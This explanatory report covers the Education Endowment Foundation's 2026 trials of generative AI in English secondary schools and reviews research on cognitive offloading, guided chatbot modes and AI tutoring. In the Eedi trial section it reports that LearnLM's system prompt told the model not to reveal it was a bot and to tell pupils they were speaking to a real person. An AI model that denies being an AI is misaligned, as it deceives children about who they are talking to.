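# The Education Endowment Foundation's three trials of generative AI and pupils' learning

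## What the EEF announced in November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that tests teaching methods in English schools, launched three trials of how generative AI affects what pupils learn, and invited secondary schools to sign up. Generative AI (GenAI) is software, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, that produces text or other content in reply to a request. The pupils will be in Year 9 (ages 13 to 14) and Year 10 (ages 14 to 15), before they take GCSE exams at the end of Year 11. The research teams plan to work in schools in spring and summer 2027, so there are no results yet.

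All three are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign pupils, classes or schools to different treatments and then compare scores. They follow from a research fund of up to £2.5 million, which the EEF opened in June 2026 with the press release *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*.

All three trials concern cognitive offloading, which means handing a thinking task to something outside one's own head, as people do when they use a shopping list or a calculator. In its call for research proposals, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), the EEF narrowed the term to mental work, such as recall, planning, reasoning or drafting, that a learner gives to a GenAI system instead of doing it themselves. A pupil who asks Copilot for the outline of an essay on *Macbeth* has offloaded the planning.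 If the teacher set the essay as practice in planning, the pupil has missed that practice, but if the teacher cared about the use of quotations, the outline may have left more time and attention for them. The EEF wants to know whether offloading makes room for deeper thinking or cuts out the effort that learning needs.

### The three trials

| | Maths homework | Science revision | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
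| Research team | Verian | Behavioural Insights Team | University of Leeds, with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research |
| School year | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 9 |
| Subject | Maths | GCSE science | Biology |
| AI tool | Google Gemini in its Guided Learning mode | Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, in guided and standard modes | AI tools (the announcement names no product) |
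| Comparison | Six weeks of guided AI against usual maths homework support | Revision with guided AI, with standard AI and without AI | Learning with AI tools against learning without them |
| Test | In-class assessment of maths knowledge | Unaided test one to two weeks after a revision session | Test of learning and retention about three weeks later, with a study of how well pupils judge when to offload a task |
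| Schools sought | Up to 51 | Up to 63 | Up to 20 |

The three trials cover up to 134 schools in total. Verian is a research agency, the Behavioural Insights Team is a company that began as a unit of the British government, and the National Centre for Social Research is an independent institute that runs large surveys. An unaided test is one that pupils sit without access to AI.

"Standard" and "guided" are settings of the same chatbot. In standard mode it answers whatever question the pupil types. In guided mode it asks the pupil questions and gives hints before giving the answer, or instead of giving it. Suppose a pupil's homework is to find the original price of a jacket that costs £48 after a 20% reduction. A chatbot in standard mode will typically explain that £48 is 80% of the original price, divide 48 by 0.8 and give £60. The pupil can copy that down in a few seconds, or read the working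 and learn something from it.

In guided mode, the chatbot might respond to the same question by asking what percentage of the old price is left after the reduction. Some pupils will make the common mistake of adding 20% to £48, which gives £57.60. The chatbot might then suggest checking this by taking 20% off £57.60, which gives £46.08, not £48. A pupil who keeps going reaches the same £60, but has to notice that £48 is 80% of the old price, which is the reason teachers set the question. Other pupils may give up without an answer, which is one reason to test guided modes rather than assume that they work. Only the science revision trial directly compares the two modes.

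The trials are open to state-funded mainstream secondary schools in England, which excludes private schools, special schools and schools elsewhere in the United Kingdom. Taking part is free, but a school needs suitable computers or laptops and a reliable internet connection, and its staff must help with the tests and surveys. Schools must also follow their usual safeguarding policies and meet some additional requirements. The exact eligibility rules differ between trials. The equipment requirement may exclude some schools with old computers or too few of them, which is a concern because the research has a particular interest in poorer pupils.

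### Why the EEF wants the trials

Part of the EEF's case is that pupils are already using these tools. In the launch announcement, the EEF says that two-thirds (66.5%) of 13- to 18-year-olds are using AI to support their literacy and learning, citing a report from the National Literacy Trust, a charity that promotes reading and writing.

The figure is accurate but loosely described. It comes from *Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025* (Picton, Clark and Bonafede, 2025), which used the Trust's Annual Literacy Survey, run from January to March 2025. Of the 63,810 people aged 13 to 18 who took part, 50,848 answered the questions about AI. Almost all of these (96.9%) had heard of generative AI, and 66.5% of those who had heard of it said they had used it at least once, for any purpose. Among those who used AI at least once a month, 60.9% used it for help with homework.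 The Trust finds its schools through its own networks, newsletters and social media followers, so the sample is very large but not random.

The same survey found that AI use rose from 37.1% in 2023 to 77.1% in 2024, then fell to 66.5%. As use fell, the share of users who turned to AI at least weekly rose from 31.1% to 45.6%. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a newer poll, for which the polling company Survation interviewed 2,087 teenagers across the UK. It found that 60% currently used generative AI and 51% had used it for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the 66.5% and the 60% do not show a trend. Both figures are high enough that a school cannot assume only a few of its pupils use AI.

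The literacy survey's figures on copying are more relevant to trials that involve 13- to 15-year-olds and are partly concerned with poorer pupils. A quarter (25.1%) agreed that when they used AI for homework they usually just copied what it told them, up from 20.9% a year earlier. Picton and colleagues found that 26.8% of those aged 13 to 16 agreed, compared with 10.0% of those aged 16 to 18. The difference by family income was smaller. Among pupils who received free school meals, the usual marker of disadvantage in English data, 30.0% said they usually copied, compared with 24.0% of other pupils, although the two groups were about equally likely to have used AI. If copying does harm learning, poorer pupils may bear somewhat more of the harm, but the survey did not measure learning.

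Becky Francis, the EEF's chief executive, said most research so far has looked at how AI can support teachers, leaving "significant gaps in our understanding of its impact on learning", especially the possible risks to knowledge retention and critical thinking. Francis described the trials as a response to these gaps and said schools need trustworthy evidence to decide when, where and how pupils should use AI.

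That is a fair description of the EEF's own studies of GenAI, which have measured whether it saves teachers time, but less so of the wider literature. The EEF's June 2026 evidence summary lists several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) of generative AI's effects on learners, most of them favourable. One pooled 68 studies, but 80% of these came from higher education, and the EEF noted that research in this field has often looked only at short-term effects. There are few good experiments that test schoolchildren some time after they stop using a chatbot.

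### The charity behind them

The Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, set up the EEF in 2011 in partnership with another charity, Impetus, with a founding grant of £125 million from the Department for Education. In 2022 the government added a second endowment, which the EEF puts at £137 million, to fund it until at least 2032. Its stated purpose, on the page *Who we are, and what we do*, is to break the link between family income and educational achievement. It does this mostly by summarising research, paying for new research and helping schools to use the results. Each new piece of EEF research therefore includes a question about disadvantaged pupils, meaning those from poorer families. A method that raised average scores but widened the gap between rich and poor pupils would do poorly by the charity's own standard.

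The EEF's main work is commissioning trials. It commissioned more than 160 RCTs in its first ten years, according to *The Education Endowment Foundation* (2024), a book chapter about its work. It usually has one organisation deliver a programme and pays another to measure the effect. For example, the National Foundation for Educational Research evaluated Maths-Whizz, an online tutoring system from the company Whizz Education. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reported on 63 schools and 10,369 pupils. The EEF separates the two roles because organisations connected to an approach typically find larger effects when they evaluate it themselves, as it warns in its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023).

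The rule has exceptions. In *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, an EEF trial in colleges that also runs in 2027, the Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guidance being tested and is also evaluating it. The EEF has named a single team or consortium for each of the three pupil trials, but the chatbots belong to outside companies, and none of the research teams has its own chatbot to sell.

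Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has given the EEF $2.4 million for a three-year project, a financial tie that readers of the eventual Gemini results should know about. The EEF announced the grant in *Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*. The money is for an open-source tool to help teachers find and use research on technology, and is separate from the trials.

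### How a trial turns into a number

The literacy survey illustrates why the EEF wants experiments. Among young people who did not enjoy reading, 28.6% usually copied AI's homework answers, compared with 17.0% of those who did enjoy it. If a researcher found that copiers did worse in English, it would therefore be hard to tell whether copying was the cause or weaker readers were copying more. Random allocation avoids this problem.

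A trial arm is one of the groups compared in a randomised trial. Under the plan for the EEF's *BITUP*, a trial of text messages to parents, the evaluators would randomly divide the families in each of 100 schools into two arms. Parents in one arm could receive a text about the days their child had missed whenever attendance fell below 95% in a half term. For the other arm, the school would carry on as usual. Because the division is random, each arm should have a similar mix of parents, such as anxious and relaxed or rich and poor. If attendance then differs between the arms by more than chance would explain, the texts are the likely cause.

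The next difficulty is the unit. Five marks may be a large gap on one test and a trivial one on another, so researchers divide the gap between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores usually spread:

effect size = (average score with the treatment − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

In a worked example from the Chartered College of Teaching's *Introduction to research*, two groups of children take a 20-mark test on a story. The morning group averages 15.2 and the afternoon group 17.9, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The 2.7-mark gap is therefore about 0.8 standard deviations (2.7 ÷ 3.3). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the afternoon group scores higher than about 79% of the morning group.

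The EEF converts standard deviations (SD) into months of additional progress because few teachers think in standard deviations. In its guide's table, an effect below 0.05 SD counts as no months, 0.05 to 0.09 as one month, 0.10 to 0.18 as two, 0.45 to 0.52 as six and 0.96 to 1.00 as twelve. The EEF credits smaller classes with two months and homework in secondary schools with five, though it rates the evidence on homework as very weak. The EEF's project page, *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme*, reports one month for Maths-Whizz. An effect in the one-month band would move a pupil ranked exactly in the middle of a hundred classmates ahead of two to four more of them.

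Converting effect sizes into months of progress is useful but easy to over-read. The same table would put the afternoon group ten months ahead on the story test, which is implausible for a difference of 2.7 marks on one story. Short tests on something pupils have just studied can produce large effect sizes, because a little extra knowledge covers much of the test. A gain of a tenth of an SD on a broad maths exam may be a greater achievement. An effect size therefore means little unless readers know what the test covered, how long after the lesson pupils took it, and whether they could still use the chatbot.

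## Experiments with ordinary chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Students often do better work while they have a chatbot, but the gain may shrink or vanish when they later take a test without it. In some experiments, they score lower on that test than students who never had the chatbot. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research relevant to schools for Stanford University (K-12 is the American term for schooling up to about age 18). It found that students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but that results were mixed once they did not.

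Better work done with AI is by itself little evidence that pupils have learned more, just as getting more sums right with a calculator doesn't show progress in arithmetic. Teachers need to know whether pupils learn as much from an hour of practice with a chatbot as from the hour of ordinary practice it replaces.

### The maths experiment in Turkey

The early experiment closest to the EEF's trials took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with nearly 1,000 pupils. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes in the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades took part in four 90-minute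 sessions, which covered about 15% of the maths course. In each session, pupils practised problems and then sat a closed-book test.

The trial compared three groups of pupils. One practised from their textbook without AI. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window where they could ask for anything, including the answer. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints without giving away the answer. The results below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

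| Trial arm | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Unaided test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (plain chatbot) | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints only) | 127% more | No difference |

For illustration, suppose a typical pupil without AI solved 10 practice problems and then scored 60 on the test. A pupil with GPT Base would have solved about 15 problems and scored about 50. A pupil with GPT Tutor would have solved about 23 and scored about 60.

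An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggested that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice, and did worse on their own as a result. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) points out that GPT Base already had the practice questions in it, so pupils could get a solution almost at once. GPT Tutor gave hints that pupils had to turn into a solution themselves, so they practised at least some of the steps they would need in the test.

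That explanation is plausible, but the two chatbots differed in more than one way. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the teachers' guidance, as Walker, Fesler and colleagues noted in Stanford's second review, from November 2026. Better-informed hints may have mattered as much as the refusal to answer. The result may therefore not apply to the guided modes of Gemini or Copilot, which normally have no teacher's notes on the problem a pupil is working on.

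GPT Tutor's users solved more than twice as many practice problems as the pupils without AI but showed no additional learning on the test. Pupils who overestimate their learning have less reason to revise, and Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reported that pupils with AI did overestimate it, even the high achievers.

The experiment covered one school, and pupils took the test too soon after the practice to show whether the loss lasts. GPT-4 also made more mistakes in maths than current chatbots do. A more reliable chatbot gives better explanations, but its answers are also safer to copy, so it is hard to say whether the loss would be larger or smaller today.

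### Studies of writing and reading, 2024 to 2026

Several other early experiments used university students and a single session. In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (2024), Stadler and colleagues gave 91 students in Germany 20 minutes to research a scientific topic and write recommendations, some with ChatGPT-3.5 and others with Google search. According to Fesler and colleagues, the ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but reasoned and argued less well. They had the chatbot throughout, so AI made their work worse even while they could use it.

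Psychologists would explain this with cognitive load theory, which holds that the effort of making sense of material produces learning, while other effort, such as hunting for the right page, teaches a student little. A chatbot can remove both kinds of effort. Perhaps the students with Google had to open several pages, notice contradictions between them and decide which to believe, while ChatGPT gave its users one fluent answer with that work already done.

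Fan and colleagues, in *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2024), studied university students who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing a gap in an argument and deciding how to fill it. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's summary, the ChatGPT users showed signs of leaving this monitoring to the tool, compared with students helped by a human teacher. The finding is about how the students worked, so it is weaker evidence of harm than a lower score on a later test would be.

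*Your brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) became much better known. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 55 undergraduates, postgraduates and university staff as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity (links between activity in different parts of the brain) and felt less that the essay was their own. Walker and colleagues report that 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in the other groups. Kosmyna and colleagues called the danger "cognitive debt", in which people save effort now and lose ability later.

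This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. With 55 people in three groups, 83% is about fifteen people and 11% is about two. Lower connectivity during a task may only mean that someone is doing less of the task, so it is not evidence of lasting damage. Forgetting a sentence is not the same as failing to learn the subject, although it suggests that the ChatGPT users had given little thought to the wording. None of the participants was a school pupil.

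A Brazilian experiment provides better evidence on how long the effect may last. Barcaui (2025) asked 85 business undergraduates to prepare a presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or with traditional resources, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored lower, but they had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Their lower scores may therefore reflect the shorter study time rather than a less effective way of studying.

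Only one of these studies involved English pupils of the age the EEF is interested in. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 Year 10 pupils study two passages using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, note-taking or both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used the chatbot alone. The pupils nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more. No group only read the passages, so the experiment could not show whether using a chatbot is worse than reading alone.

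### When an ordinary chatbot helped

In 2026 two American experiments with ordinary chatbots found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates a fixed amount of time to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI, and supervisors watched all of them. The AI users then scored higher on an unaided test, and they still had a smaller lead a week later.

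Part of the reason seems to be that the students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. This is close to what the EEF means when it asks whether offloading can make room for deeper thinking. These students also enjoyed the work more. Those who used AI mainly as a tutor kept their gains, while the gains faded among those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use the chatbot, so the ones who asked for explanations may just have been more interested in the topic.

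The other experiment, by Anand and Idan (2026), followed 179 students, mostly in engineering, who spent three days studying machine learning. According to Walker and colleagues, those with ChatGPT gained more knowledge than those with other resources. Students who were better at writing requests and checking the replies benefited most.

The fixed time limit may explain much of the difference between these results and the Brazilian one. A student who finishes writing early in a supervised session has to stay and may use the time to read, whereas at home the same student can stop working. The task also matters. Pupils do maths practice problems to rehearse a method, so a chatbot that supplies the solution removes most of the point of doing them. But a student writing an essay on a new topic can hand over some of the drafting and still have plenty to learn.

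### The "learning penalty" from AI homework help

If chatbots harm learning by saving pupils time, the harm should appear in homework. Researchers cannot easily run an experiment on homework, because they cannot stop the comparison group from using a chatbot at home. Two studies from 2026 use records of pupils' work instead.

Rismanchian and colleagues, in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform, by American students from fifth grade to college. They compared text problems, which a pupil can paste into ChatGPT in seconds, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students began to spend less time on text problems than on graph problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% for text problems relative to graph problems. If students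 had previously got 80% right, that would mean a drop to 75%.

The comparison is clever because laziness, pandemic disruption or a change in teaching should affect both kinds of problem. The drop is an average over all students, many of whom presumably never used ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may be considerably larger. Four of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The paper by Strömberg and colleagues covers more pupils and reports much more worrying results. It follows 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools, about 90% of all secondary pupils in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education authority asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers matched the answers with 30 months of homework scores, homework times and exam results.

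They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes rather than levels. Suppose, on a scale where 100 is the average for pupils not using AI, that pupils who started using AI in October had scored 101 in September and 82 the next spring, while pupils who never used AI went from 100 to 101. The users fell by 19 points when they might have been expected to rise by 1, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 points. The method works only if the two groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Before the users adopted AI, the two groups' exam averages were almost identical and moved in parallel.

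After about six months of AI use, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher and they spent about 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The losses averaged 27% in social science subjects, 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, the losses rose with use, from about 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

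The likely reason is copying. About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI and scored highly on it, but then did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks. This suggests that most users did badly because they spent less time studying, not because the chatbots made each hour of study less useful.

Supporters of AI in schools have taken encouragement from that last group, perhaps too much. An inquiry to Strömberg for *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay strongly critical of AI in education, found hardly any very diligent users. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four spent over 65 minutes on homework. Even the users who kept up their hours did no better in exams than classmates without AI.

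The 20% loss might arise because pupils who were losing interest in school both took up AI and stopped working. Strömberg and colleagues reply that sudden falls of this size almost never happen otherwise. Only five pupils who were not using AI saw their marks drop by more than 20% over six months. This is a good argument that loss of interest does not explain the whole effect, but it may still explain some of it. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a podcast on the child-development website BOLD, raised further doubts. Pupils reported their own AI use, and the researchers measured homework time only indirectly, from the school platform, and said little about the quality of the exams. However, exams that used the same papers across the whole county showed a similar loss, of about 23%.

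The size of the effect is itself a reason for caution. A loss of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to take a pupil from the middle of a hundred classmates to about 92nd place. The researchers explain that averaging marks across subjects makes the standard deviation unusually small, and that the loss within a single subject is about half as large, or roughly 0.7 SD. Even that is more than the benefit the EEF credits to secondary homework. Its estimate of five months of progress corresponds to less than 0.45 SD, so a pupil who gave up homework altogether should lose no more than that. Chinese pupils may depend more on homework than English ones, the EEF's figure is based on weak evidence, and the researchers suggest that pupils who miss the practice then struggle to follow later lessons. Still, an English school should not expect a loss this large based on results from one Chinese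 county.

The most quoted figures, losses of 18% in the college entrance exam and 24% in the high-school entrance exam, need even more care because they apply to pupils who had used AI for two years or more by June 2025. Few pupils in the county were using it in 2023, so these estimates come from a small group of very early adopters. Across all AI users, the average loss in the entrance exams was 7%. More hopefully, the loss after five months of use fell from about 25% for pupils in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025.

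### Why the average study looks so positive

The meta-analyses alone would not reveal these concerns. The Education Endowment Foundation cites four in its call for research, all favourable. Zhu and colleagues (2025) pooled 26 studies from primary school to university and found a positive overall effect on learning. Ma and Zhong (2025) found the same in 34 studies, along with a lower mental load. Dong (2026) concluded that generative AI improved educational outcomes more than traditional approaches did, including in writing and higher-order thinking. Han and colleagues (2025), in the review of 68 studies mentioned earlier, also reported mostly positive results, but warned that the research often lacked robust designs and long-term follow-up.

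The average effect in a meta-analysis depends on what its studies measured. For example, a meta-analysis might combine three studies. In two of them, students write an essay with ChatGPT, and markers prefer these essays to ones written without it, by 0.8 and 0.6 SD. In the third, students take an unaided test and score 0.1 SD below the comparison group. The average would be a gain of more than 0.4 SD in "learning outcomes", although the only study that tested learning found a small loss. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary, identifies the choice of outcome measures as a key weakness of meta-analyses of AI in education.

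Unfair comparisons have a similar effect. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 14 of those meta-analyses by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana. In one of the underlying studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions. The sessions would probably have helped without AI too. Another study counted a fall in anxiety after chatting with a bot. O'Neill also found impossible statistics and references to papers that did not exist.

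Publication bias is another problem. Journals tend to print positive results, and researchers tend to leave other results unpublished. This distorts the evidence most when studies are small. With 25 students in each group, a difference must be nearly 0.6 SD to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, only the small studies that overestimated it roughly threefold by chance would reach significance. A meta-analysis of those studies would produce a large estimate with high statistical confidence.

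Publication bias seems to have inflated the reported effects of AI in education. František Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, reanalysed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell to 0.196 SD, about a third of its original size, with a plausible range from zero to 0.323. By the EEF's table, this would still be worth three months of progress. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9. An average over such different uses of AI is almost no guide to any one of them, and the 67 meta-analyses included older kinds of AI as well as chatbots.

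Wang and Fan's prominent 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT reported large benefits. Its publisher retracted it in 2026 because, as Government Technology reported, discrepancies had undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis. Lawson and colleagues had meanwhile re-examined the studies behind that paper and one other meta-analysis. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* summarises their finding that most of the studies had not given the ChatGPT group and the comparison group similar teaching, so nobody could tell whether the chatbot or the teaching had made the difference.

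### Stanford's two reviews

For their March 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford started with 818 papers and kept the 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Fourteen of these concerned students, half of them at university and half in high school, and none took place in an American school. The review concluded that chatbots designed for tutoring looked more promising than general-purpose ones, but it relied heavily on the Turkish experiment for this.

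The AI Hub for Education, the Stanford group behind both reviews, published the second on 10 November 2026, less than three weeks before the EEF launched its trials. By then the collection had grown to 1,686 papers. Walker and colleagues added 32 strong studies, bringing the total to 52. Of these, 42 concerned students.

After the new studies, Walker and colleagues put less emphasis on the type of chatbot and more on what students do with it. They now think AI is more likely to help students learn when it explains unfamiliar material than when it does their work, although neither use reliably improves learning. Their view changed largely because ordinary chatbots helped in the two American experiments, and some new trials of guided tools also did not show an advantage over direct answers. The new view fits the evidence better than the old one, but it rests mainly on comparisons between studies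 that differed in many other ways, including the students' age, the subject and the chatbot.

The reviews draw mainly on preprints, and a language model does much of the initial screening. Neither Fan and colleagues' essay study nor the Chinese homework study is among the 52. Walker and colleagues found no good evidence on whether gains last beyond the short term, and little on whether AI widens or narrows the gap between richer and poorer students. The evidence on stronger and weaker students is mixed. In an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), access to ChatGPT widened the gap between programming students with more and less prior knowledge. In the Chinese homework study, the top third of pupils lost 24% and the bottom third 16%.

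Few of the 52 studies are relevant to the EEF's purposes. Only the Turkish experiment and the English note-taking study randomly gave schoolchildren an ordinary chatbot, compared them with others who had none, and tested what they had learned. Both used models that OpenAI had released by early 2023.

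## Experiments with AI tools that guide pupils instead of answering, 2025 to 2026

In the Turkish experiment, pupils whose chatbot gave only hints avoided the loss other chatbot users suffered, but they learned no more than pupils without AI. Chatbot companies soon offered similar tools to everyone. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August, and Microsoft's Copilot now has a guided mode too. Newer trials of guided tools have found some gains, mostly where an adult chose the task, kept pupils working at it or checked what the chatbot wrote.

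### How a guided mode works

A guided mode usually runs on the same model as the standard mode, with different instructions. The software gives the model these instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the pupil's first message and which the pupil doesn't see. Google and Eedi, which runs a maths platform for schools, published a complete system prompt in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), their report on a trial in UK classrooms.

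The prompt specified "a clipped, Socratic style", which means short questions that lead pupils to find their own mistakes. The model had to ask one question at a time, address the pupil's particular misunderstanding and never give the answer. It also had to let pupils leave if they wanted to.

The software then added information about the pupil to the prompt. Eedi has a library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each wrong option matches a common misconception. When a pupil chose a wrong option, the model received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It also received the pupil's predicted score on the quiz. The prompt included an instruction to help with more advanced ideas if the pupil was likely to score 80% or more, and to use brief, simple language if the pupil was likely to score under 50%.

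One question was to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r is −2. The right answer is 8 + 8, or 16. A pupil who thinks that −2 squared is −4 will get −8 + 8, or 0. A chatbot with Eedi's instructions might ask the pupil what −2 times −2 is and, once they reply, ask them to try the sum again.

Gemini's Guided Learning normally has no such notes, so it can identify a pupil's misunderstanding only from what the pupil types, and it can't do so if the pupil types only the question.

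For the UK trial, Google used LearnLM, a version of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for teaching conversations. Because fine-tuning changes the model itself, its tendency to ask questions and give hints should depend less on the exact wording of the prompt. Google has since built the same abilities into the main Gemini models.

Pupils can usually avoid the guidance, which is an obvious weakness of these tools. In an ordinary account, they can turn guided mode on or off, and a pupil who finds the questions annoying can paste the problem into another chatbot. Researchers can remove part of the temptation by locking pupils' accounts to guided mode, as Google did with Guided Learning in Sierra Leone. But a trial with locked accounts measures how guidance affects pupils who receive it, and provides little evidence of whether they would choose it at home.

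### AI tutors and human tutors

Google and Eedi ran their UK trial over seven weeks in May and June 2025. It involved 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10, the same year groups as in the EEF's trials, at five secondary schools. The pupils' classes already used Eedi for about an hour a week.

When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, the 91 in the comparison group saw a hint that Eedi had written in advance for their mistake. The other 74 went into an online chat, and each time the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would work alone or supervise LearnLM. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

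| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any question on the topic right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second-attempt figures are weak evidence of learning, since the pupils had just discussed that very question and had only three options left. The next topic is a better test because pupils faced a new problem before the platform offered any help. Pupils who had used LearnLM did 10 percentage points better on it than those who had received written hints, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But a chat probably takes longer than reading a hint, so some of this gain may come from the extra time.

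The lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is more striking but much less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google and Eedi estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM's version was better and called this "a clear advantage", which is too strong for a range that includes zero. The result is based on how pupils did on the next topic, so it does not show what they remembered a month later. Because the same pupils had both kinds of chat, the trial could not measure the effect of working with one kind for a whole term.

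Pupils saw the same screen whether or not AI was drafting the messages, so excitement about a new technology cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of chat. They had agreed beforehand that their tutors might use AI. The model's prompt included an instruction not to reveal that it was a bot, and a sample reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. That was partly true in this trial, because a teacher approved each message, but it would be false if a chatbot were working alone.

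The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, accepted 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without any changes. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Their edits are the most useful part of the trial for anyone considering unsupervised chatbots. The most common reason for an edit, in 44.3% of cases, was pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described children who had found the answer and wanted to go, while LearnLM continued to ask how they had got it.

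Without a tutor, those pupils would have received the extra questions. Some might have learned from them, and others would have closed the chat window. The trial therefore shows that AI can help a qualified teacher to tutor well, but not how well LearnLM would have done on its own.

A larger trial of the same approach began in 2026, again with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involves 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at 10 UK schools for 12 weeks, and uses STAR Maths, a standardised test from the company Renaissance, to measure learning. It compares four kinds of help:

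- practice questions and recorded videos, with no tutor
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the pupil's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with more information about the individual pupil
- a human tutor without AI

Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026. The trial mainly tests whether knowing more about a pupil helps the AI tutor better. The outside test is a big improvement on the first trial's measure, because a pupil could do well on the next Eedi question without becoming much better at maths. A human tutor again reviews every AI message, so this trial, like the first, will not measure an AI tutor working alone.

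Human supervision limits how cheap such tutoring can be. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* discusses the first Eedi trial alongside another trial of AI in live chat-based maths tutoring. Both trials found that the AI could improve pupils' results. *Research Notes* also raises the question of how to weigh lower costs against the value of a personal connection with a human tutor.

A December 2026 study by Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes textbooks and runs exams, compared an AI tutor, a human tutor and web search among students aged 16 to 18 in England. The organisation's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

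This does not contradict the Eedi result, because Eedi's pupils had both an AI tutor and a qualified teacher. It also settles little for schools, because few could give every pupil a private tutor, and the realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually a textbook, a search engine or nothing. But if an AI tutor gets the maths right and pupils still learn less from it, better maths alone will not close the gap.

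### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google has also tested Guided Learning, the tool that the EEF's maths homework trial will use. The company worked with Fab AI, an organisation that promotes technology for the children who are learning least, and published the results as *Teaching with Gemini* in May 2026.

The trial took place in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, from October to December 2025. It included 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The other classes had their usual lessons.

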